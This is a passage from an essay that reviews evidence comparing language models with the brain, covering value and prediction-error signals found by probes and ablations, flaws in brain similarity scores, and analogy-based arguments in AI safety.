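
Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, give another reason for caution. In wrong responses, they looked for the step after which the model's continuations almost never reached the right answer. A dopamine-like signal should dip at that step. But in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, no single probe they tested located it more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step based only on the response's length. They did not test the coordinates that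 Xu and colleagues found, and they used different Qwen models.

The same study shows how much a probe's results depend on its design. In 76% of pairs, one probe scored a response with a fatal step higher than a response that had stayed recoverable. Another probe, trained differently but applied to the same activations, did so in 40%. Probes could recover either ordering from the activations, so finding one of them does not show that the model relies on it.

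### Coordinates and neurons

In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a unit inside a multilayer perceptron that combines its inputs and responds nonlinearly. Xu and colleagues instead use the word for a coordinate of the residual stream, which holds the sum of what the layers have added to it and computes nothing itself.

The choice of coordinates is also partly arbitrary. An engineer could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the weights to match, and the model would produce the same text, but the signal in coordinate 1517 would be spread over thousands of coordinates. Dopamine neurons are not arbitrary in this way, because each one has a cell body and its own connections.

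In practice, training seems to favour certain coordinates. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of value coordinates in a Qwen model with those in two models that developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. The original shared about 44% of these coordinates with each descendant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The term "sparse" therefore describes a real property of these models, but "neuron" suggests more than this overlap shows.

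The overlap also shows that reinforcement learning did not create the value coordinates from nothing. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, presented in 2026, similarly argues that models already had an underlying representation of how well things were going before the reward training. Its experiments rewarded and punished models in a maze of neutral symbols and extracted the activation patterns that went with each outcome. Adding the punishment pattern outside the maze led to negative self-reports and made words for failure and impossibility more likely. Unlike the advantage, a representation of how well things are going can remain after training ends.

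### What the ablations removed

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the value coordinates affect the model's performance. Setting them to zero in the 7-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%. Setting random coordinates to zero left accuracy at about 74.6%.

The effect is suspiciously large. A model that gets 1.2% right has probably lost much more than an estimate of its chances, since a student who lost all sense of how an exam was going could still solve many of the problems.

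One possible explanation is that the coordinates are simply large. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. These activations hardly vary with the input, and the model needs them to work properly. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that they start in the first layer of every model it covers, including Qwen, and that the residual stream carries them forward. The ablations that Xu and colleagues compared with other controls were in layer 2.

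This explanation was tested by removing several known kinds of outlier instead of the value coordinates. In layer 2, accuracy was 76.0% without the massive activations and 65.8% without "rogue dimensions", which are coordinates that dominate measures of similarity. It was 37.0% without the value coordinates, so the best-known outliers don't explain the result.

The value coordinates could still be larger than average as a group. Setting 30 coordinates with a typical size of 1 to zero moves the residual stream by √30, or about 5.5, while doing the same to 30 coordinates with a typical size of 5 moves it by about 27. Random coordinates would be a fair comparison only if they were equally large. Xu and colleagues list large activations as a possible confound and leave it to future work, along with the question of whether the probe would select the same coordinates if the model answered the problems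 again. They also credit an independent preregistered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

Replacing each coordinate with its average over many problems would be more informative than setting it to zero. This would remove any information the coordinates carry about which problems the model was likely to solve, but keep their average contribution. If accuracy still collapsed, the coordinates' size alone could not be the reason.

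Even then, the coordinates might matter for something other than value. Before the model begins to answer, its chance of success depends largely on the problem, so a probe can predict success from the topic or difficulty. In these experiments, the length of the question alone predicted success with an average AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the value coordinates. Removing information about the problem would also make it harder to solve. An influential coordinate can even have a mundane role. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) traced coordinates with extreme activations in the last layer to a tendency to predict common words.

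The paper does not report ablating the dopamine coordinates. In a related test, Xu and colleagues set the top 20% of value coordinates to zero in early layers, and the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1517 shifted. Removing 20% at random had little effect. This may mean that the error signal depends on the value signal, as the TD equation requires. But if removing the value coordinates disrupts the model in general, many later signals should change, whatever they represent.

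### Whether the model learns from the signal

A TD error is used to correct predictions, but these experiments don't show the model correcting a prediction with it. The weights stayed fixed throughout, and in the guided search the researchers read the signal and used it to choose the next paragraph.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) shows how developers could connect an internal estimate to learning. During reinforcement learning, a small estimator predicts the reward from the model's activations, and this prediction replaces the group average in the advantage. This brings the advantage closer to a true reward prediction error because the expected reward now comes from inside the model. But the training software still connects the estimate to learning, and removes that connection when training ends.

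A model with fixed weights can also learn from its context, meaning the text it has already received. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models their earlier answers with a numerical score for each, and the models' answers improved as this record grew. Such a model could in principle use TD learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that earlier work proved that a transformer with suitable weights performs one round of TD updates in each layer.

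*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that an ordinary language model does something like this. Llama 3 70B played a text game in which it chose left or right twice. The first choice led to an apple or an orange and earned nothing, and the second earned points. To do well, the model had to connect its first choice with points that came later, which is the problem TD learning solves. It often found the best strategy within 30 rounds, and its choices matched those of a TD learner better than those of a learner that considered only immediate rewards.

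The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and found a feature in layer 34 whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. The feature's activity jumped when they changed the rewards without warning. Switching off this one feature made the model earn fewer points and behave less like a TD learner. Reversing and amplifying it also weakened the later layers' representations of values and errors.

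This is stronger evidence than a probe, because the intervention affected learning and the quantities that a TD error should update. But the control was weak, because the researchers switched off the feature least correlated with the TD error, which may have been barely active. They also found the TD-error feature in a game with explicit points, so the result doesn't show that the model computes reward errors when it solves a maths problem or holds a conversation.

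A signal can have the right effects when researchers manipulate it and still play no part in normal learning. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied how models repeat a sentence structure they have just read. Both people and models do this more after a surprising sentence, which suggests that they learn from error. The researchers extracted activation patterns from such sentences and added them to a model's activations as it processed a new one. The patterns contained information about the error, and editing that information changed which structure the model preferred. But the unedited patterns did not produce a larger effect after surprising sentences.

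The obvious next step is to test the dopamine coordinates in both directions, by adding them to a model that lacks them and removing them from a model that has them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for features that reinforcement learning strengthened. The disturbance would have to be the same size as in the control condition. If the signal is a TD error, raising it after a bad step should make the model rate similar steps more highly later in the same context, not just write more confidently.

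A stronger test would copy Steinberg and colleagues' blocking experiment with rats. A model would first learn from its context that a light predicts points, and then see a light and a sound together before the same points. Normally, it should learn little about the sound. If researchers artificially raised the supposed error signal when the points arrived, and the model began to treat the sound as a predictor too, the signal would play the same part in the model's learning within a context as dopamine played in the rats' learning.

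## Differences in architecture and the limits of similarity scores

Few comparisons of brains and models have evidence as direct as the blocking test would provide. Some rest on architecture, such as the claim that a transformer can't monitor conflict because it has no feedback loops, or that it can because it has "attention". Others rest on a similarity score, which measures how well a model's activations predict recorded brain activity.

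### Which architectural differences matter for control

Feedback is the architectural difference that matters most for conflict monitoring. Connected areas of the cortex usually send fibres to each other, and neurons are active continuously, so a conflict signal can change how the brain processes a stimulus while the person is still looking at it. In a transformer, a signal from a late layer can reach the early layers only through the text the model writes.

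Developers can remove this restriction. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a language model trained to repeat the same block of layers many times before it chooses a token. The researchers could also make it stop once another round barely changed its prediction, so that it spent more rounds on tokens whose predictions took longer to settle. Although the researchers supplied the stopping rule, a language model can evidently use more computation on difficult items without writing extra text.

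Brains and models also learn differently. The connection between two neurons changes mainly in response to what is happening nearby. A common simplified rule for the striatum is

change in connection ∝ sender's activity × receiver's activity × dopamine.

Developers train transformers with backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose an input *x* passes through a weight *w*₁ to a hidden unit *h*, and then through a weight *w*₂ to the output, where the error is *e*. If the units simply add up their inputs, the updates are

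change in *w*₂ ∝ *e* × *h*

change in *w*₁ ∝ *e* × *w*₂ × *x*

The update to *w*₁ depends on *w*₂, the weight of a connection further along. Neuroscientists know of no way for information about a synapse's strength to reach another synapse upstream, so most doubt that the brain uses backpropagation in exactly this form.

The cortex might use an approximation of backpropagation. Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) found that a network can still learn when fixed random numbers replace the later weights, *w*₂, in the update to the earlier weights, because the forward weights gradually align with the random ones. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) showed that a network with prediction errors at every layer can come close to backpropagation using only local changes. *Backpropagation and the Brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) proposes that feedback connections nudge neurons towards better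 activity, and that each synapse changes according to the resulting difference in activity. The evidence that the cortex does any of this is still indirect.

For conflict monitoring, the learning rule affects how a monitor might develop, but not whether a finished system has one.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline are more relevant. They come from small groups of cells whose fibres spread through much of the brain, and they change neurons' gain, which is how strongly neurons respond to their other inputs. One proposed route from the ACC to control runs through the locus coeruleus and relies on noradrenaline.

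A transformer has no chemical broadcast, but it can adjust gain numerically. Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found units near the end of the network that change the overall scale of the output scores while barely affecting their order. If "blue" leads "red" by 1 point, the odds favour "blue" by 2.7 to 1. Doubling the scale makes the lead 2 points and the odds 7.4 to 1. But if "red" is the wrong answer and is ahead, higher gain makes the network more certain of it. Control in the Stroop task requires strengthening one pathway relative to the other, which scaling all the scores together does not do.

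Conflict adaptation takes place from one trial to the next, and a model can keep information from the previous trial in its context, so its lack of lifelong learning matters less than it might seem.

Whether a body matters depends on the theory of the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). In the expected value of control theory, concentrating is unpleasant, so people save it for when it is worthwhile. A language model doesn't tire, though it may have learned to keep its written reasoning short if developers penalised length during training. The 2001 conflict-monitoring loop doesn't need a body, because it uses only the activations of competing responses.

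### Attention as a weighted average

The word "attention" suggests that a transformer already has the faculty that people use to ignore the word and name the ink. In a transformer, it is the name of a calculation. An attention head computes a query vector *q* for the current position, and a key vector *k* and a value vector *v* for every position it can draw on. It then computes

output = ∑ᵢ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

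where the weights *a*ᵢ are the softmax of the scores *q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*, and *d* is the length of the key vectors. The weights add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Suppose one position holds the ink, with a value of (1, 0), and another holds the word, with a value of (0, 1). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the output is (0.8, 0.2).

GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model used in many comparisons with the brain, has 1,200 attention heads, 25 in each of its 48 layers. Each head computes its own attention weights for every token. One head might copy from the previous token whatever the task. The model has no single focus and no limited resource that it has to direct.

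In the Stroop network by Cohen and Huston, human attention corresponds to the extra input from the colour-naming unit, which strengthens one pathway in response to the instruction. A transformer could do something similar if the instruction changed the queries so that heads collected more information about the ink. The heads would then be carrying out control, but we would still need to explain what had changed their queries. Having attention heads does not show that a model has this kind of control, since the models that wrongly answer "red" have them too.

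### How researchers compute a similarity score

Similarity scores avoid arguments about which part corresponds to which by comparing activity directly. People read or listen to some text while researchers record their brain activity, and the same text goes through a model. For each voxel (a small block of brain in a scan), the researchers fit a linear regression from the activations in one layer to the recorded response:

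predicted response = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here the *x* values are the model's activations, and the regression estimates the weights. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 activations, but one widely used experiment has only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a regression could fit those sentences perfectly even if the activations were random numbers. Researchers therefore fit the weights on part of the data and test the predictions on the rest. Most also use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

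Because recordings are noisy, even a perfect model of the brain would not predict them perfectly. Researchers estimate the best achievable result, the noise ceiling, from how well the recordings agree with one another. *Low-Rank Tensor Encoding Models Decompose Natural Speech Comprehension Processes* uses responses to five repetitions of one story, while *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* compares each participant with the average of the others. The score is often

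score = correlation between predicted and recorded responses / ceiling.

With a correlation of 0.24 and a ceiling of 0.32, the score is 0.75.

A trivial variable, such as a sentence's position in a passage, can account for much of a similarity score. Suppose people read passages of four sentences, and one voxel's response falls steadily through each passage, from 10 to 8, 6 and 4. The meaning of each sentence also adds or subtracts 1, regardless of its position. Position then contributes a variance of 5 and meaning a variance of 1, so a regression on position alone explains 5/6 of the variance, or 83%. A language model's activations also contain information about position, because word order matters for predicting text. The model could therefore explain the same 83% even if it represented no meaning the way the brain does.

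### High scores and what earns them

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on two of them and 32% on the third. Models that predicted the next word better tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.44), while performance on other language tasks did not predict the scores. They concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Even with random, untrained weights, GPT-2 XL averaged about 51%, which suggested that the transformer architecture was itself somewhat brain-like.

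The "nearly 100%" score is relative to low ceilings, which were correlations of 0.32 and 0.17 for the two datasets. A perfect score therefore meant explaining only about 10% of the variance in one set of recordings and 3% in the other. The rest was noise, or at least activity too inconsistent for this method to predict.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found that earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. This is a problem because brain activity changes slowly, and neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings for reasons that may have nothing to do with language.

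To measure how much this helped, they built a model with no linguistic information. It gave each passage its own code and gave neighbouring sentences similar codes. With random splits, this model predicted the passage recordings better than GPT-2 XL. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in another. If researchers hold out whole passages instead, it scores zero, because it has no information about passages outside its training data.

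With whole passages held out, sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% and 100% of what the untrained GPT-2 XL explained in the two experiments. This removes most of the support for the idea that the architecture itself is brain-like. For the trained model, the researchers added simple features step by step, including static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context, and sense embeddings, which distinguish between meanings of a word, such as "mouse" the computer device and "mouse" the animal.

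| Features included | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance accounted for, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The same researchers extended this work to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). With better data splits, models that process words in context no longer reliably had higher similarity scores when they were better at next-word prediction. Once the regression included simple features, adding GPT-2 XL significantly improved the predictions for only about 3.4% of voxels in the passage data.

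Other choices of method also changed the results. In the passage data, the layers that scored best with random splits tended to score worst when whole passages were held out. Models that read in one direction beat models that read in both directions in 51.1% of comparisons when the researchers took activations only from the last token of each sentence, but in fewer than 10% when they averaged over the sentence.

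Nastase's *Open reviews* (2025) accepts the criticism of random splits but warns against applying it to the whole field. Most published studies hold out continuous stretches of data, and larger studies, including one with scans of 100 people, have found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores. The three disputed datasets have five to ten participants each. The analyses also covered only regions that respond strongly to all sentences, which may leave little variation between sentences for a language model to predict. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these datasets and report that only one of 28 studies using other recordings used random splits.

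Position may also be less trivial than it looks. In one of the datasets, activity at many electrodes rises word by word as people build up the meaning of a sentence, and a feature that only counts words would account for this rise. So when a simple feature explains a score, the brain may still be doing something complicated, but the score can't show that the model does the same thing.

Newer studies often include more of these controls. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (2026), for example, checks whether word frequency and predictability could explain its results.

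### Shared information or shared computation

Even a score that survives good controls may reflect shared information about language. Antonello and Huth's *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) points out that the middle layers of language models usually match brain recordings best, even though the last layers predict words best. If the brain resembled the models because both predict words, the last layers should match the recordings well. Instead, learning to predict words may be a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes.

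*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity in similar regions in all three languages, so the correspondence was not specific to English. But the prediction scores changed little from layer to layer, and representations that included context did not consistently predict activity better than fixed word vectors. Both results would be expected if the scores mainly reflected word meanings that persist from the first layer to the last.

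Context does seem to matter in other data. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025), a language model's representations of whole picture captions matched activity in visual regions better than the averaged representations of the captions' words did. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) goes beyond correlation by training models to predict brain activity poorly while trying to preserve their ability to model text. These models did worse on language tasks than control models that kept their match to the brain, so the information that models share with the brain is useful for language. The experiment doesn't establish that the two systems compute this information in the same way, since removing information about word meanings would harm both the match to the brain and performance on language tasks.

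Jia's *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) sets a much higher standard, with four tests. A model must beat simple features and scrambled controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy selectively when Jia removes a relevant ingredient, and come close to the level of agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 comparisons passed any of them. A signal that Jia planted in simulated data passed all four, so the tests can be passed.

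But in one of the datasets, comparisons between different people's brains also failed the test of similarity patterns, so failing that test is weak evidence against a language model. Also, only 35 of the 414 prediction scores were above zero even before Jia compared them with controls. The models predicted these recordings badly, so the result may not apply to studies in which they predict well.

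*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that, for language, researchers currently have no criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation, partly because they don't understand the brain's processing stages well enough. Interventions like those in earlier sections could provide a criterion for narrower claims, such as the claim that a model measures conflict and uses the measurement.

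Most language scores have little bearing on that claim. According to *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), the brain's language network supports language selectively and is not responsible for logical or social reasoning. Schrimpf and colleagues took their scores from this network, which does not include the ACC, so a high or low score doesn't show whether a model has a conflict monitor.

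### Results that depend on the modeller's choices

Researchers used similarity scores for vision before language, and the same doubts arose about their use for vision. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2023) argue that many scores come from natural photographs, in which different features tend to occur together. A cat usually has a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a model that responds to fur can predict activity in a brain region that responds to shape.

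Geirhos and colleagues (2019) created another conflict task by separating these cues, using pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard vision network. This difference doesn't show up with ordinary photographs.

This seems to be a fault of particular networks and their training rather than of neural networks in general. ViT-22B, a much larger vision model that Google described in 2023, chose the shape 87% of the time. But a high similarity score would still have been misleading about ResNet-50.

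The regression step makes it harder to identify the right model, because it can stretch and recombine a model's activations to fit the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this by generating simulated human judgements from each of 20 vision models in turn, then fitting all 20 to the results. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had produced the data. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes a more demanding comparison, based on how each brain region relates to all the others.

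Research on grid cells shows how a network's resemblance to the brain can come from the researchers' choices. These neurons, which lie near the hippocampus, fire when a rat is at any corner of an imaginary triangular grid covering the floor. They may help the rat work out its position from its own movements, which is called path integration. A network model in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) produces both the grids and accurate path integration, but its designers chose the connections. Later, several groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid cells by themselves, which seemed to explain why animals have them.

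Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 such networks. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those developed anything like grid cells. The outcome depended heavily on how the networks had to report their position. In the earlier work, they were trained to output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to a single location. Grid cells rarely appeared when this activity was a simple bump around the location. They appeared when a ring of inhibition surrounded each bump, but only for certain widths. A bump with a ring has a characteristic spacing, which the network can reproduce across the whole floor.

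Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that their theory had already identified the conditions under which grid cells appear, and that it explained why some networks lack them. This defends the theory well, but if the conditions include a particular output format, path integration alone doesn't explain grid cells, and researchers still have to show that the brain meets the other conditions.

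*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) is more optimistic about the field. It concludes that grid cells are the most efficient code for space that also allows path integration, and that successive theories have nearly converged. But it warns that an effect in a trained network may come from many different choices about architecture or training. Likewise, if researchers found conflict units in a network trained on Stroop items, they would have to vary the network's design and output format and see whether the units kept appearing before concluding that the task itself produces them.

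### Naming the parts of a model

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (July 2026), Sun, Lu and colleagues divided language models into parts, the way neuroscientists divide the cortex into regions. They extracted sparse features from small open models and grouped the features that responded to similar tasks. They settled on 270 groups, called parcels, and gave them names such as "Contradiction Analysis" and "Binary Fact-Check".

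The parcels predicted brain activity during story listening with an average correlation of 0.407 across ten language-related regions, compared with 0.367 for the best alternative and 0.123 for word rate alone. These correlations correspond to roughly 17%, 13% and 2% of the variance. Suppressing parcels linked to an ability lowered the probability of the right answer more than suppressing unrelated ones. Steering one model by adjusting parcels raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%.

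These results suggest that the groups are not arbitrary, but the groups' names imply more than that. The "Contradiction Analysis" group, for example, responds to contradictions in the text, which are different from competition between the model's own possible answers.

The link to named brain functions is weaker still. The researchers took their descriptions of brain regions from Neurosynth, a database that connects regions with the terms used in studies that report activity there. Such a description can lead to the reverse inference discussed earlier, because a region active in many tasks has many labels. The researchers then measured how similar these descriptions were to those of the parcels. A parcel and a region could match because people use words like "control" for both. The parcels did predict activity in brain networks associated with control, but the participants were only listening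 to stories. Sun, Lu and colleagues present the map as a basis for comparison "without implying biological equivalence".

Researchers can also compare a model with the brain by looking for a counterpart to a known brain response. The N400 is a scalp potential that appears about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word doesn't fit the sentence. In *In Machina N400*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) tested Phi-2, a small language model with 32 layers. They gave it 1,520 sentences, half of which ended absurdly ("The baker near the school bakes sunlight"). A probe could reliably tell the absurd sentences from the others only in layers 18 to 30, with a peak AUC of 0.723 at layer 22. They compared this with human reading, in which the brain seems to register odd meanings only after some earlier processing.

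They recorded no brain activity, however, and a layer is not a unit of time. The probe was also very crude. It received a single number for each sentence, the average of all the activations in a layer. Information can be present in a layer without changing the average, so the probe's failure in early layers doesn't show that the model had not yet registered the anomaly. In fact, another measure, of how many dimensions the activity occupied, differed between the two kinds of sentence in layers 1 to 6. (Some of that difference may come from the words themselves, since the absurd endings used different nouns.)

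The N400 is also not a very selective test. According to *Linguistics and human brain* (2026), even simple models that estimate how surprising a word is from the few words before it predict changes in the N400. The N400 responds to unexpected meanings, so even a perfect counterpart in a model would be closer to the surprise signal in Llama than to a monitor of competing responses.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

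Ablation seems to be a more direct way to find out what a part is for, but its results can be misinterpreted. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried it on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. They ran three video games on a detailed simulation of the chip and disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. Nearly half made no difference, about as many were necessary for all three games, and a few hundred affected only one or two. Someone who interpreted these results like a brain-lesion study might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

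The chip's transistors carry out elementary operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a 1 into the fifth column of a sum, and only Donkey Kong adds numbers that large. Removing the transistor would stop Donkey Kong but not the other games, even though it only does arithmetic that any game could use.

Recording from the chip was misleading too. Some transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as a neuron's activity varies with a stimulus, but this was little help in working out what those transistors did.

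One objection is that evolution may have given the brain more specialised parts than engineers put into a general-purpose chip. Another is that a whole video game is a crude measure of behaviour, and a neuroscientist would choose simpler tasks and compare many of them. Both objections call for more careful ablation, and they also apply to language models, which have to use the same weights for every kind of text.

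Removing Hu's features mainly harmed answers to mismatched words, and removing the value coordinates of Xu and colleagues ruined a model's maths. But the features and coordinates could both be like the Donkey Kong transistors, which were necessary for a task without being specialised for it. To rule this out for a supposed conflict monitor, researchers would need to predict the effects of increasing its activity as well as removing it. If it does monitor conflict, increasing its activity while the model processes a word in matching ink, where there is no conflict, should reduce interference from the next mismatched word.

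## Brain analogies in AI safety arguments

Most safety arguments that draw on the brain rest on analogy: the brain and an AI system are alike in one respect, so they are probably alike in another. Few rest on interventions. Philosophers of science have developed ways to tell strong arguments from analogy from worthless ones.

### How an argument by analogy works

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because they resemble Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out Reid's argument in a kind of table that the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced:

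| Earth | Mars |
|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on an axis | Turns on an axis |
| Supports life | May support life (the inference) |

Each row compares the two planets, while each column raises the question of whether one planet's features are related to each other. Hesse required that the features in a column be causally linked, and that the two planets have no known difference in anything essential to that link. Reid's argument is weak because turning on an axis and having a moon do little to explain why Earth supports life.

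A similarity can count against the conclusion of an analogy, though John Stuart Mill thought that every similarity adds some probability to the conclusion unless it is known to be irrelevant. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Antarctica is more like Mars today than like the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But ancient Mars is the better candidate for life, because cold makes life harder.

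Hesse's causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to metal points. The philosopher Paul Bartha (2010) therefore requires only that the known similarities be clearly connected in some way to the inferred feature in the familiar case, and that the new case have no critical difference. By this standard, a claim about the brain must be sound before anyone applies it to AI.

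Written in terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives the value of a parallel:

odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(parallel | mechanism) / *P*(parallel | no mechanism)

In an invented example, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a conflict monitor, then finds that the model makes more mistakes on incongruent Stroop items, as people do. Suppose 90% of models with a monitor would show this effect, and so would 85% of models without one, since two competing habits are enough to produce it. The finding then multiplies the odds that the model has a monitor by about 1.06, which raises the probability from 20% to 21%.

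Ten parallels of this strength would raise it to 31%, but only if they were independent. Parallels between people and language models usually aren't, because a model picks up many human habits from a single cause, its training on human writing.

If 60% of models with a monitor would show a particular finding, but only 5% of those without one would, the finding has a likelihood ratio of 12 and would raise the probability of a monitor from 20% to 75%. One unusual similarity can be stronger evidence than a long list of ordinary ones. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound and saw their tails curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and it did.

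### A missing control system

Patel and colleagues found that two models failed on long lists of coloured words. They attribute the failure to the design of transformers, which, according to their abstract (reprinted by Neuroscience News), "lack an explicit architecture for the executive control of attention" found in humans. They conclude that human-like mechanisms are crucial for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Patel told Dolan that the group has begun to explore how to build executive control into current models.

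They present this as a limit on what models can do, but it would matter for safety too. A model that stops following the instruction "name the ink" after ten words might also stop following "don't delete anything" during a long task.

The argument depends on the assumption that a deep learning system without a dedicated control architecture like the brain's can't have general control. But a missing structure doesn't always mean a missing ability, since whales live in the sea without gills. The argument therefore needs evidence both that a control system produces the ability in people and that nothing else could produce it.

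Size alone makes a large difference in models without a dedicated controller. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the distracting word misled models more than people in every model family, which supports Patel's view that the weakness is widespread. But most of the gap between models and people was in the smaller models. If the missing controller fully explained the weakness, making a model larger shouldn't help.

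The open models that de Langis and colleagues tested also did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, but *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that stronger models do much better. On the easier version, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 got between 80% and 86% of answers right and completed all six rules. They almost never stuck to an old rule after it had changed. This error, called perseveration, is a classic sign of frontal-lobe damage in people. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% right on the same test and perseverated on about a third of trials. It seems unlikely that this gap exists because OpenAI built an executive control system into GPT-5 and xAI left one out of Grok.

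Some models pass one test and fail the other. GPT-5 also struggled with the long Stroop lists, according to PNAS Nexus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy collapsed on lists of 40 words, but in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) it found the first card-sorting rule in an average of 12.0 trials, compared with 12.9 for people. A general lack of executive control can't easily explain both results.

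Claude did this well when it reasoned in writing about text descriptions of the cards, which Patel would regard as avoiding the test. Safety, though, depends on how the whole system behaves, including its written reasoning and tools. Users need to know if a model keeps to its instructions only when it reasons in writing, but that is a different problem from being unable to keep to them.

The human evidence for the comparison is also uncertain. Cipolotti and colleagues found no sign that damage to the ACC impaired Stroop performance, so a model's lack of an ACC is a poor reason to expect it to fail. The models' Stroop results justify testing whether models keep to their instructions during long tasks, but they don't show that only a purpose-built control system would help. A developer who added one would still have to run the same tests.

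### An interface modelled on the ACC

*Do We Still Need Scientists?* (Barak, 2026) uses the ACC to argue for a different way of connecting people with AI. Barak, who advises brain scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on AI, argues that the neocortex evolved around the limbic system, an older set of structures for emotion and motivation, and still depends on it. Because AI is now adding another layer on top of human thinking, Barak argues, it needs a similar connection to human judgement.

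According to Barak, the ACC connects the older brain systems with the newer ones. It detects when emotion and reasoning disagree, and keeps the conflict unresolved so that neither prevails too early. Barak contrasts this with a chat window, which only transmits messages between a person and an AI. He proposes an interface that would store the user's values and compare the AI's answers with them. It would also track where the AI is unreliable, slow the interaction when the stakes are high, and record when the user's intuition turned out to be right.

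The argument assumes that the ACC mediates between emotion and reason. Under the 2001 theory, the ACC only measures competition between responses, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether it does even that. Barak also cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could no longer make decisions properly although their reasoning seemed intact. But their damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a different region. The link between the ACC and good judgement is therefore doubtful even in people, and Bartha's first condition isn't met.

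The brain also differs from a person using AI in that the cortex and emotional systems share one body, so a bad decision hurts both. An AI system loses nothing when its user makes a bad decision, and a very capable one might not need its users at all.

Barak's proposed interface, which tracks an AI's errors and slows the user down before an important decision, might still prevent mistakes, but the evidence for that has to come from testing it on users. If neuroscientists proved that the ACC only estimates the value of searching elsewhere, that would be no reason to drop either feature.

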